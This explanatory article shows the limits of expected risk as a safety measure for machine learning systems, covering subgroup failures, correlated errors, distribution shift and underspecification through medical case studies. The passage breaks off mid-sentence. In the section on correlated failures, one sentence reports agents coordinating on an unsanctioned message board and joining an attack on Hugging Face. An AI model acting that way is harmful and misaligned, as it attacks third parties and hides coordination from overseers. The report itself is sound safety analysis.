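# Beyond expected risk: how to judge whether a machine learning system is safe to deploy

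## What does expected risk measure, and when is it enough?

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. A developer collects cases with known answers, such as X-ray images that doctors have already diagnosed, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers come close to the known ones. The finished program, called a model, then handles cases that nobody has answered yet. To train a model, or to choose between two, developers need to measure how good the answers are. They usually use the mean loss per case, and statisticians call its true value the expected risk.

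Few people have reason to object to deploying a spam filter because its average loss is low. A low average is harder to rely on for systems that read scans, steer cars or advise people about their medicines, because a few of their errors may injure or kill. Whether it justifies deploying such a system depends on what goes into the average and on what users know about the cases the system will face.

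### Loss, expected risk and the test average

A loss is a number that measures how bad the outcome of one case is. If x is the input (the scan), y is the correct answer (the diagnosis) and h is the model, then h(x) is the model's answer and the loss is L(h(x), y). In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. When the answer is a quantity, developers often use the squared error (h(x) − y)², which counts an error of 10 a hundred times as much as an error of 1.

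Expected risk is the average loss over the probability distribution of cases:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

The capital letters mean that the case is random, and E means that each possible case is weighted by its probability. With the 0-or-1 loss, R(h) is the probability of an error, so an accuracy of 95% is the same as an expected risk of 0.05.

Nobody can compute R(h) directly, because nobody has the full distribution. Developers have a sample of m cases, and from it they compute the empirical risk:

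R̂(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

If the m cases come independently from the distribution, the law of large numbers implies that the empirical risk approaches the expected risk as m grows. The typical gap between them is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss from case to case. For a model that errs on 1% of cases, the typical gap on a test of 10,000 cases is about 0.1 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests will show an error rate between 0.8% and 1.2%. The formula holds however complicated the model is and whether or not anyone understands how it works, which is a large part of why the test average became the standard measure.

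The guarantee holds for a model that the developer fixed before looking at the test cases. It does not extend to the training data, because the algorithm picked h for doing well on them. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) gives the standard account. With enough data, the empirical risk converges to the expected risk for all candidate models at once. With little data relative to how flexible the candidates are, the model with the lowest empirical risk may have a high expected risk. Developers therefore limit that flexibility and keep a separate test set.

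### Risk in engineering, and two kinds of uncertainty

Engineers use "risk" in a similar but not identical sense. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adapts its definitions from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. The report defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment, and safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, and a system is safe if its safety risk is below that level.

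This leaves open how frequency and severity combine. Most analysts multiply them, so if severity is measured in deaths, the risk of an accident is the expected number of deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this use of "risk" in risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, an assessment of nuclear power plants known as WASH-1400.

An engineer's risk, summed over all possible accidents, is calculated the same way as R(h), but from a different quantity. Engineers measure severity in injuries or deaths, while the loss in most machine learning measures the distance between an answer and a label. A developer who reports a low expected risk has therefore not yet reported a low risk in the engineer's sense, and the two can talk for some time before noticing that they mean different things by "risk".

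Both calculations need probabilities, which may not be available. Aleatoric uncertainty is the chance variation that remains even when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the probabilities, the model or the possible outcomes. If a die may be loaded, a few hundred throws will reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but they won't make a single throw of a fair die more predictable. Decision theorists make a similar distinction between decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are known, and decisions "under uncertainty", where they aren't. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives roulette as an example of the first and a choice between two dinner parties as an example of the second. In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) adds that, strictly speaking, almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and people who treat the probabilities as known are choosing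 to simplify. That simplification is fairly harmless for a machine part with a long record of failure data, but much less so for a new type of part whose failure rate experts have guessed.

### Why safety takes more than a low expected loss

In *Analysing Safety*, Möller (2005) rejects the common view that safety is just the inverse of risk, because every statement of risk is an estimate and this definition leaves out how much the estimator knew. Möller, Hansson and Peterson developed the alternative that the machine learning literature later adopted, which defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about unwanted outcomes that are severe enough to be harms.

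Hansson's best argument for including uncertainty is an example in which a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic analysis puts the chance of its sinking extremely low, and a cost-benefit analysis finds that lifeboats would cost over 1,000 million dollars per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks the naval engineer should still include lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong, and if they are, the result may be a disaster. The Titanic had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger, but lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

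A defender of expected risk can fairly reply that the doubt should go into the calculation. Suppose the analysis gives a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of sinking, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is 1 in 100. The combined chance is then about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times the original figure, and the lifeboats may be worth having. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) want safety assessors to do something like this explicitly, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where the prior assessment was badly wrong. Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility of its own error. The disagreement seems to depend on whether anyone could defend the 1 in 1,000 figure. If so, expected risk can account for the doubt, but if the figure is invented, it is more honest to treat the ignorance as a separate consideration.

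Varshney, a researcher at IBM, applied the definition to machine learning. Outcomes have costs that society can measure, sometimes with difficulty, and an unwanted outcome is a safety matter only if its human cost exceeds some threshold. Outcomes above the threshold, such as a missed tumour but not a blurred second of video, are severe failures. Safety requires developers to reduce both the expected cost of severe failures and their own ignorance about them. Empirical risk minimisation, the textbook procedure of choosing the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, addresses only the expected cost, and Varshney identifies four gaps in the procedure. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), a longer treatment written with the engineer Homa Alemzadeh, gives useful examples.

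The data used to train or test a system may come from a different distribution than the cases it handles in deployment. Statisticians have methods to correct for this problem, called distribution shift, but the methods require some knowledge of the deployment distribution, which may be unobtainable. At IBM, Varshney worked on a model to predict which employees would resign within six months. Some of its most predictive features came from contracts that required the staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. The pattern was real in the records but would not have held in later years. The team noticed this only because it had insisted on a model made of readable rules.

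Even a sample from the right distribution can contain no examples from regions where cases are rare. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion, with nobody similar in the data. The prediction for such a person depends on the model's inductive bias, the assumptions that type of model uses to extend a pattern beyond its examples. Those assumptions may be right, but the data provide no evidence that they are.

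The number of uses also matters, because the law of large numbers describes what happens over very many cases, and a clinic may apply a diagnostic model to only a handful of patients. If the model errs on 1% of patients and a clinic uses it on 20, there is an 18% chance of at least one error, which would make the clinic's own error rate 5% or more. Varshney classifies this as uncertainty, which is an odd fit because, when the distribution is known, the fluctuation is aleatoric (due to chance), and learning more about the distribution would not remove it. The fluctuation still matters to the clinic, which is affected by the outcomes of its own 20 patients rather than the average over all clinics.

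Finally, the loss itself may not measure harm to people. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on loan approvals for solar panels among the rural poor in India. Including the applicant's surname raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points, but surnames in that region also strongly indicate religion and caste, so the more accurate model was less fair. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, the applicant wants a loan regardless, and society wants equal treatment of groups. The usual loss function reflects the lender's interest. The same error can also harm one person far more than another, but a loss that depends only on h(x) and y can't account for that difference. The solution is to let the loss depend on the input too, as L(x, h(x), y), and to include harm to people in its values.

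So the four points are not equally strong objections to averaging. With a better loss function, the developer can still minimise an average. The wrong distribution and the empty regions are more serious problems, because the developer does not know what average is being computed, or has no data on the part of it that matters. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts engineers' remedies for this kind of ignorance into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards.

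### Consequential and low-stakes applications

Varshney's 2016 paper divides machine learning applications into two types. In Type A, predictions support decisions that can change a person's life, such as medical diagnoses, loan approvals and prison sentences. In Type B, the system makes many predictions with low individual stakes, as when a streaming service chooses how far to compress the next few seconds of video or a web portal chooses which news story to put at the top. Varshney holds that minimising expected risk is enough for Type B, so not all of machine learning needs to adopt the practices of nuclear engineering.

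The division rests on the claims that Type B applications carry less severe harms, which needs little defence, and that they involve less epistemic uncertainty. A web portal can train on billions of data points, try out variants on live users and measure average performance over millions or billions of clicks. Varshney concedes that high stakes and high uncertainty need not go together, and presents the link as an observation about the applications of the day. Varshney and Alemzadeh apply the same division to what they call data products, such as advertising placement, media recommendation and spam filtering. They accept that a biased advertisement might steer somebody towards a lower-paid job and so to a poorer life, but they do not count such a delayed and hypothetical harm as a safety issue.

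A general-purpose chatbot does not fit neatly into either type. It has the scale of Type B, with enormous numbers of exchanges, most of them about recipes or the wording of an email. But people also ask it whether two drugs are safe together or whether a chest pain can wait until Monday, and a wrong answer to these questions has immediate Type A consequences. The chatbot's scale seems unlikely to bring the knowledge that scale brought for the web portal. The portal's operator sees within seconds whether a user clicked, and the click is the outcome that matters to the operator. A chatbot's operator seldom learns what the user did about the chest pain. Nor does a large number of conversations amount to coverage, because, as the National Academies observe, models of this kind can generate content over a seemingly endless range of topics, which makes the conditions in which people use them harder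 to characterise for safety purposes.

Opinions on what counts as harm have also changed. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) report growing pressure to extend AI safety beyond physical injury, especially to how AI systems reinforce systemic harms. On that wider view, even the biased advertisement is a safety problem. The severity test still applies, but it works better on uses than on products. One chatbot can be Type B when asked for a recipe and Type A when asked about chest pain, and an average over both uses will almost entirely reflect the recipe requests.

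### When the average is a good guide

Expected risk is enough to judge a system under three conditions, which the video service comes close to meeting. First, the operator knows the distribution or can sample from it freely, so the test average describes the cases that will occur. Second, the cases are many and roughly independent, so good and bad luck cancel out and next year's total loss will be close to the forecast. Third, the losses are small and comparable, so a reduction in one kind of error makes up for an increase in another. When all three conditions hold, choosing the model with the higher expected risk means choosing more harm.

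*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) reports a discussion among members of a National Academies committee. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that machine learning has generally concentrated on average-case accuracy, whereas in safety-critical systems "we're worried about the worst-case accuracy", particularly near pedestrians and human workers. The worst case is the greatest loss over a stated set of inputs, groups or distributions. A model's average loss can fall while its worst-case loss stays the same or rises.

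The committee also quantified the gap. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, while established methods for safety-critical software can bring the failure rates of critical subsystems below one in a billion. Taken at face value, these rates differ by a factor of 50 million, which the committee considers essentially impossible to bridge by statistical learning alone. The rates are not directly comparable, because a mislabelled image does not necessarily lead to a crash. A car's camera sees the same pedestrian in frame after frame, and its radar may catch what the camera missed. But extra frames and sensors close the gap only to the extent that their errors are independent, which cannot be determined from the camera's average test error.

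### Systems P and Q

Suppose two systems do the same job, and each would handle 1,000,000 cases a year. System P causes a minor harm, with a loss of 1, in 1% of cases and never does anything worse. System Q causes the same minor harm in 0.5% of cases, but in one case per million it causes a severe failure, with a loss of 4,000.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm (cost 1) | 1 case in 100 | 1 case in 200 |
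| Severe failure (cost 4,000) | never | 1 case in 1,000,000 |
| Expected risk per case | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Expected total cost per year | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Chance of a severe failure within a year | 0 | 63% |

Q's expected risk is 0.005 × 1 + 0.000001 × 4,000 = 0.005 + 0.004 = 0.009, a tenth lower than P's. The 63% is the chance of at least one severe failure in a million cases. If failures are independent, the chance of none is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 0.37, which leaves 0.63. The expected risk would be the same without that independence assumption.

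The average describes P very well, since in about 95 years out of 100 its total harm will fall within 200 of the expected 10,000. Q's total varies too much for any year to be typical. In 37% of years Q has no severe failure and the total is near 5,000; in another 37% it has one and the total is near 9,000; in the remaining 26% it has two or more and the total is 13,000 or higher. Q therefore does less harm than P in about three-quarters of years and considerably more in the rest.

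The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a starker example of the same kind of choice. One option has a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die, and the other has a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who values deaths equally and minimises the expected number must take the second option. Yet it seems morally reasonable to prefer the first, out of a special concern to avoid large disasters. Someone with that concern could choose P over Q even if every probability were known and everyone agreed how bad each outcome would be.

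Other people would choose Q, which has the lower expected risk on the stated figures. But that advantage depends on the "once in a million" rate of severe failures, which is an estimate and needs careful checking. If the true rate is 1.25 in a million, the two systems have the same expected risk. If it is 2 in a million, Q's expected risk is 0.013, well above P's, and the chance of at least one severe failure in a year is 86%.

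## What can a low average loss hide?

Even if System Q's figures are exactly right, including the one severe failure per million cases, its average loss of 0.009 leaves out things that a hospital or a regulator would want to know. The 5,000 people who suffer a minor harm each year could be a random selection of users or could all have the same rare condition. The severe failures could come years apart or all on one afternoon. The expected risk is the same either way, so knowing the probabilities more precisely would not help tell these cases apart.

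### Errors concentrated in one group

If the cases fall into groups, the expected risk is the average of the groups' own risks, weighted by each group's share p of the cases:

R(h) = p₁R₁(h) + p₂R₂(h) + …

A group that makes up 2% of the population can add at most 2 percentage points to the overall error rate, even if the model is wrong about every member. Suppose a clinic has 100,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have an unusual anatomy. Model A is wrong about 1% of the ordinary patients and 30% of the unusual ones, for a total of 980 + 600 = 1,580 errors. Model B is wrong about 1.6% of each group, for a total of 1,600. A developer who compares averages will pick A, although it makes 600 errors on the unusual patients and B would make 32.

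The developer could catch this by checking the two groups separately, but only if the records show who belongs to which. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied the case where the records don't show this. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and need different treatment. They call the presence of such unrecognised subsets in the data hidden stratification, and a model may do badly on these subsets without anyone noticing.

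Their most worrying example concerns pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. They used an existing model and a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set as having a drain or not, and they measured the model's AUC on each group. AUC is the probability that a model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

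The model had probably learned, in part, to recognise the tube. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated, although an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall figure also closely matched the published one for this type of model, so it would have given a buyer no reason to suspect a problem.

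In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026) examined a commercial tool that a Dublin hospital used to look for blood clots in the lungs on scans ordered for other reasons. Over four months in 2023, the tool analysed 4,344 scans with an accuracy of 99.6%. But only 32 of those scans showed a clot, and the tool detected the clot in 21 of them. A program that always answered "no clot" would have been 99.3% accurate.

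The 99.6% also excludes the 1,179 eligible scans that the tool never analysed, three of which showed clots. The true detection rate may be even lower, because the study treated the radiologists' reports as the correct answer and so did not count clots that both the radiologists and the tool missed.

Still, the hospital's doctors reported clots on 0.63% of these scans after the tool arrived, against 0.35% in the same months of the previous year. Radiologists may have taken extra care once they had the tool, and the effect of that care can't be separated from the tool's contribution in this study. The tool also caught all seven of the recent clots in the large central arteries. A poor result in one group is a reason to ask how those patients would fare without the system, and in Dublin they might well have fared worse.

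### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Two triage systems could each advise 1,000 patients and be wrong about 50. One sends 50 people with colds to a doctor, while the other tells 50 people with medical emergencies to wait until next week. Both have an expected risk of 0.05 under the 0-or-1 loss.

Language models show a milder version of the same pattern. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared them with physicians on three decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, needs a visit, or needs further medical resources. Most models were about as accurate as the physicians on the basic cases. The study also separated harm (care wrongly recommended or withheld) from overburden (unnecessary escalation). The physicians kept both fairly low, while the models varied a good deal.

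*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a product that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the team varied details such as the patient's race and sex. Where only one level of urgency was correct, the system advised more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases, though it never advised going to an emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it would be the same if the system had recommended 33 more unnecessary appointments instead of making those 33 errors.

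The 52% failure rate comes from 64 responses about only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes, so it is not a rate for emergencies in general. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the system made no such error in 128 responses. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), points out that the researchers made the system choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask clarifying questions, which is not how people normally use a chatbot.

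A better approach is to grade each error by the harm it could do. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 cases based on real questions that general physicians had sent to specialists. For these cases, it lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated each action on a scale from 1, meaning that taking it could cause severe harm, to 9, meaning that omitting it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

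The main systems tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. A developer who checks only whether the statements in an answer are true would miss nearly all of these omissions, because an answer can leave out a critical test without saying anything false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the omissions may be artefacts, because their automatic grader often failed to credit actions that an answer implied but did not state. They also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

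### Failures that come together

Suppose a system, like System P, handles 1,000,000 cases and fails on each with probability 1%. If the failures are independent, the expected number of failures is 10,000 and the standard deviation is √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. If instead all failures come from one shared fault, which occurs with probability 1% and makes every case fail, the expected number is still 10,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million.

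Most real systems lie somewhere between. If any two cases have the same correlation ρ between their failures, the variance of the total is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of cases and p the probability of failure. Because n is so large, even a tiny ρ matters.

| Correlation between any two failures | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 |
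| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Here, a correlation of 0.01 makes the typical deviation as large as the expected total, though it would look negligible in most studies. A health service can cope with 10,000 wrong results spread over a year, partly because patients can get a second opinion, but it may be unable to cope with a million at once. A loss that the developer assigns case by case cannot reflect that difference.

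Shared faults also undermine testing. On 99 days in 100 the fault is absent, and a developer who tests 10,000 cases on one of those days will see no failures. The formula for the gap between the test average and the expected risk, σ/√m, applies only when the cases are independent. These cases all come from the same day, so 10,000 of them provide only as much information as one.

Such dependence has ordinary causes. Many hospitals may buy products built on the same model, so a weakness in that model affects all of those hospitals. A supplier can send a faulty update to every customer at once. In Dublin, O'Herlihy and colleagues traced most of the unanalysed scans to one local fault in how the hospital's system selected and routed images. The tool skipped 62% of the heart angiograms but about 10% of the ordinary chest scans, and the fault persisted until near the end of the study.

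Using different models reduces the problem less than it would if the models failed independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested independently written versions of a conventional program on a million random cases. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the versions failed together significantly more often than expected if their failures were independent. One explanation is that programmers with similar training misread a specification in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a recent test by Nogueira and colleagues on programs written by twelve language models. Taking a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed.

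Language models share errors on ordinary questions too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and size, so models may share more of their errors as they improve.

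They also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank the applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so rejecting them everywhere was not an error. But applying elsewhere does little to help an applicant whom the models misjudge.

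*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems wrong (5.2%, 95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). No combination of the models could have caught these failures. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted about 7 such problems. The excess is suggestive at best, because the count is small and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure by all 67.

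Wu and colleagues, however, found that teams of models from different companies gave safer medical advice than models from one company reviewing their own work, provided a strong model did the final review. Different models share only some of their errors, and how much protection a second model gives has to be measured.

Systems that exchange messages can also influence one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents joined one attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 after coordinating on an unsanctioned message board.

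### How far finer reporting helps

Publishing separate figures for patients with and without a chest drain, or for missed emergencies and unnecessary appointments, would have exposed most of the problems above. But *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at products approved in Japan and found none that reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Once developers know which groups a model serves badly, they can also train it to do better on the worst-off group.

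Performance is harder to measure in small groups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used records of 50,000 women in London to test whether a Google system could replace one of the two people who read each mammogram. Overall, the system did no worse. The analysis included 723 women with cancer, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer each. The detection rate was near 50%, because the study counted cancers that emerged up to 39 months later. At that rate, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for 300 cancers and about 17 for 35 cancers.

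The group of 35 was a real one, made up of women whose cancers the clinics had imaged on Siemens machines. The arrangement with AI found 5.7 percentage points fewer of their cancers than the two human readers did, with an interval from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. That result is too uncertain to show whether the system has a problem with Siemens machines. Groups get even smaller when researchers combine attributes. Five attributes with four values each make 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of cancers in the study. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. With 29 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77% even if no group differs.

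Counting only severe errors also leaves fewer cases to compare. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 advised too little care in 7 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and Grok 4.1 in 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Severe cases of this error matter most, but there were only 2, 5 and 8 of them, and chance could easily explain those differences.

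A report of no disparity is therefore hard to interpret. *KAISEN* (2026) notes that there may be no disparity, the auditors may have examined the wrong features, or the group may have been too small, and that the report looks the same in each case.

The report omits groups that nobody has labelled. A radiologist happened to look at the missed cases and discovered the chest drain problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried an automatic method, which clusters cases by the model's internal representation of each image and then compares the clusters' error rates. It worked fairly well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It did not separate the known groups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

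Newer methods find more hidden failures. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports one automatically discovered group, men with a high body mass index, for whom the model was 89% accurate but detected only about 10% of the positive cases. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes an inherent weakness of clustering. Training encourages a network to ignore incidental features of an image, such as how the machine acquired it. If one of those features causes the failures, the internal representation being clustered may no longer contain it.

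Dividing the average more finely cannot reveal failures that happen together, because under the shared fault every group has the same 1% failure rate it would have if failures were independent. Chen proves that comparing systems two at a time is not enough either. Suppose two coins are tossed, and system A fails when the first lands heads and system B fails when the second does. If system C fails when the coins match, all three fail together a quarter of the time, but if C fails when the coins differ, all three never fail together. In both versions, each system fails half the time and every pair is statistically independent. Telling the versions apart requires recording all three systems on the same cases and counting how often they all fail.

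## What if the probabilities are not known?

System Q's rate of one severe failure per million cases is an estimate, and a test can estimate the rate only for cases like those it included. The hospital that buys the system has different patients and machines, and may not know how much the difference matters. It might matter because of shifted distributions or empty regions, two of the gaps that Varshney identified. The test may also have failed to distinguish between models that behave differently on other cases. Finally, an outcome may occur that nobody thought to list.

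### When deployment differs from the test

A test average estimates the expected risk under the distribution that produced the test cases:

R_test(h) = E_test[L(h(X), Y)]

The hospital's patients bear the expected risk under the deployment distribution:

R_dep(h) = E_dep[L(h(X), Y)]

A larger test brings the average closer to R_test but does not narrow the gap between R_test and R_dep. The National Academies note that traditional learning theory assumes a single, unchanging distribution and no longer holds when the distribution changes, which they consider inevitable in real applications.

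Anyone who wants to bound the gap has to assume something about its size. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If every loss lies between 0 and B, then

|R_dep(h) − R_test(h)| ≤ B × δ

With the 0-or-1 loss, B is 1, so a model with a 1% error rate on the test and a δ of 0.05 will err on at most 6% of deployment cases. The bound is much weaker for rare disasters. System Q's severe failure has a loss of 4,000, so even a δ of 0.0001 could add 0.4 to an expected risk of 0.009.

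We could instead assume that no kind of case becomes more than k times as common in deployment as it was in the test. Each loss then counts at most k times as much, so R_dep(h) ≤ k × R_test(h), provided no loss is negative. If k is 5, System Q's expected risk is at most 0.045. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter bound, which is the average loss over the worst 1/k of test cases. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For System Q the two bounds are equal, because far fewer than a fifth of its test cases have any loss.

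Neither δ nor k can be calculated from the test data alone. A hospital can roughly estimate k for the attributes it records, such as age, by comparing its patients with those in the test set. But if deployment includes a kind of case that the test never contained, k is infinite and the second bound is useless. A "case" here is an input together with its correct answer, so k is also infinite if a familiar input has a correct answer in deployment that it never had in the test.

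### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to American hospitals, and hundreds of them have used its model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospitalisations.

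Differences between the patients explain only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard if it picks up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis, but Epic had measured something different, and a buyer could learn little from its figure about patients whose doctors did not yet suspect sepsis.

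Results elsewhere varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65 (interval 0.61 to 0.70). Heterogeneity was 99.7%, which means that sampling noise explains almost none of the variation between sites. Even the pooled figure would therefore have been a poor forecast for any one hospital.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86 was much more accurate than its estimate for the first version, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. But the health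 systems still needed different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at 14 on the model's 100-point scale and Emory Healthcare at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

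The definition of the outcome still makes a large difference. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they applied to the same visits.

They also computed performance week by week and detected no decline in five and a half months. Decline seems common over longer periods and in other fields. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review, cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which performance degraded in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. *Validation is not enough* (2026), a study of clinical AI after deployment, distinguishes drift over time, changes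 in the patient population, and changes in workflow, such as inputs that arrive late or go missing. A software setting can change a hospital's workflow overnight, as the routing fault in Dublin showed, so a few months without a decline are weak evidence about the next few.

### Models that agree on the test and differ elsewhere

A model can score well on a test by using a bad clue, as happened with the chest drains. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obvious problem, which is that a training procedure can be underspecified. This means it could return many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently on other cases. A good model may be among them, but the developer can't identify it from the test results.

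For their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. Their accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have regarded them as interchangeable. The researchers then tested all 50 on artificially damaged versions of the same test images.

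| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |

The drop from 75.9% to 19.7% is ordinary distribution shift. The sign of underspecification is the spread in accuracy between copies, which was over 20 times wider on pixelated images than on ordinary ones. A developer could not have found the copies that handled damaged images best by choosing the highest test score, because the correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on damaged ones was too weak to distinguish from zero. The spread was much smaller for some kinds of damage, as the brightness result shows.

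They repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger network that had first trained on a much bigger image collection. Accuracy on pixelated images rose to 55.5% and the standard deviation fell to 0.8 points. But on low-contrast images, the standard deviation was 1.9 points, more than double the smaller network's. These accuracies are now dated, but the reasoning applies to any model that a developer selects by test average alone.

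The same work reports a medical example, in which ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease again differed only in their random starting values. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic that bought one of these versions and used the fifth type of camera would have had to test it on its own photographs to learn how well calibrated it was.

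### Why confidence can be high where there are no data

Most classifiers report a probability with each answer, and users naturally take a high one as a sign that the model knows the case well. It need not be. In a simple two-class model, the input determines a score s, and the model converts it to a probability with

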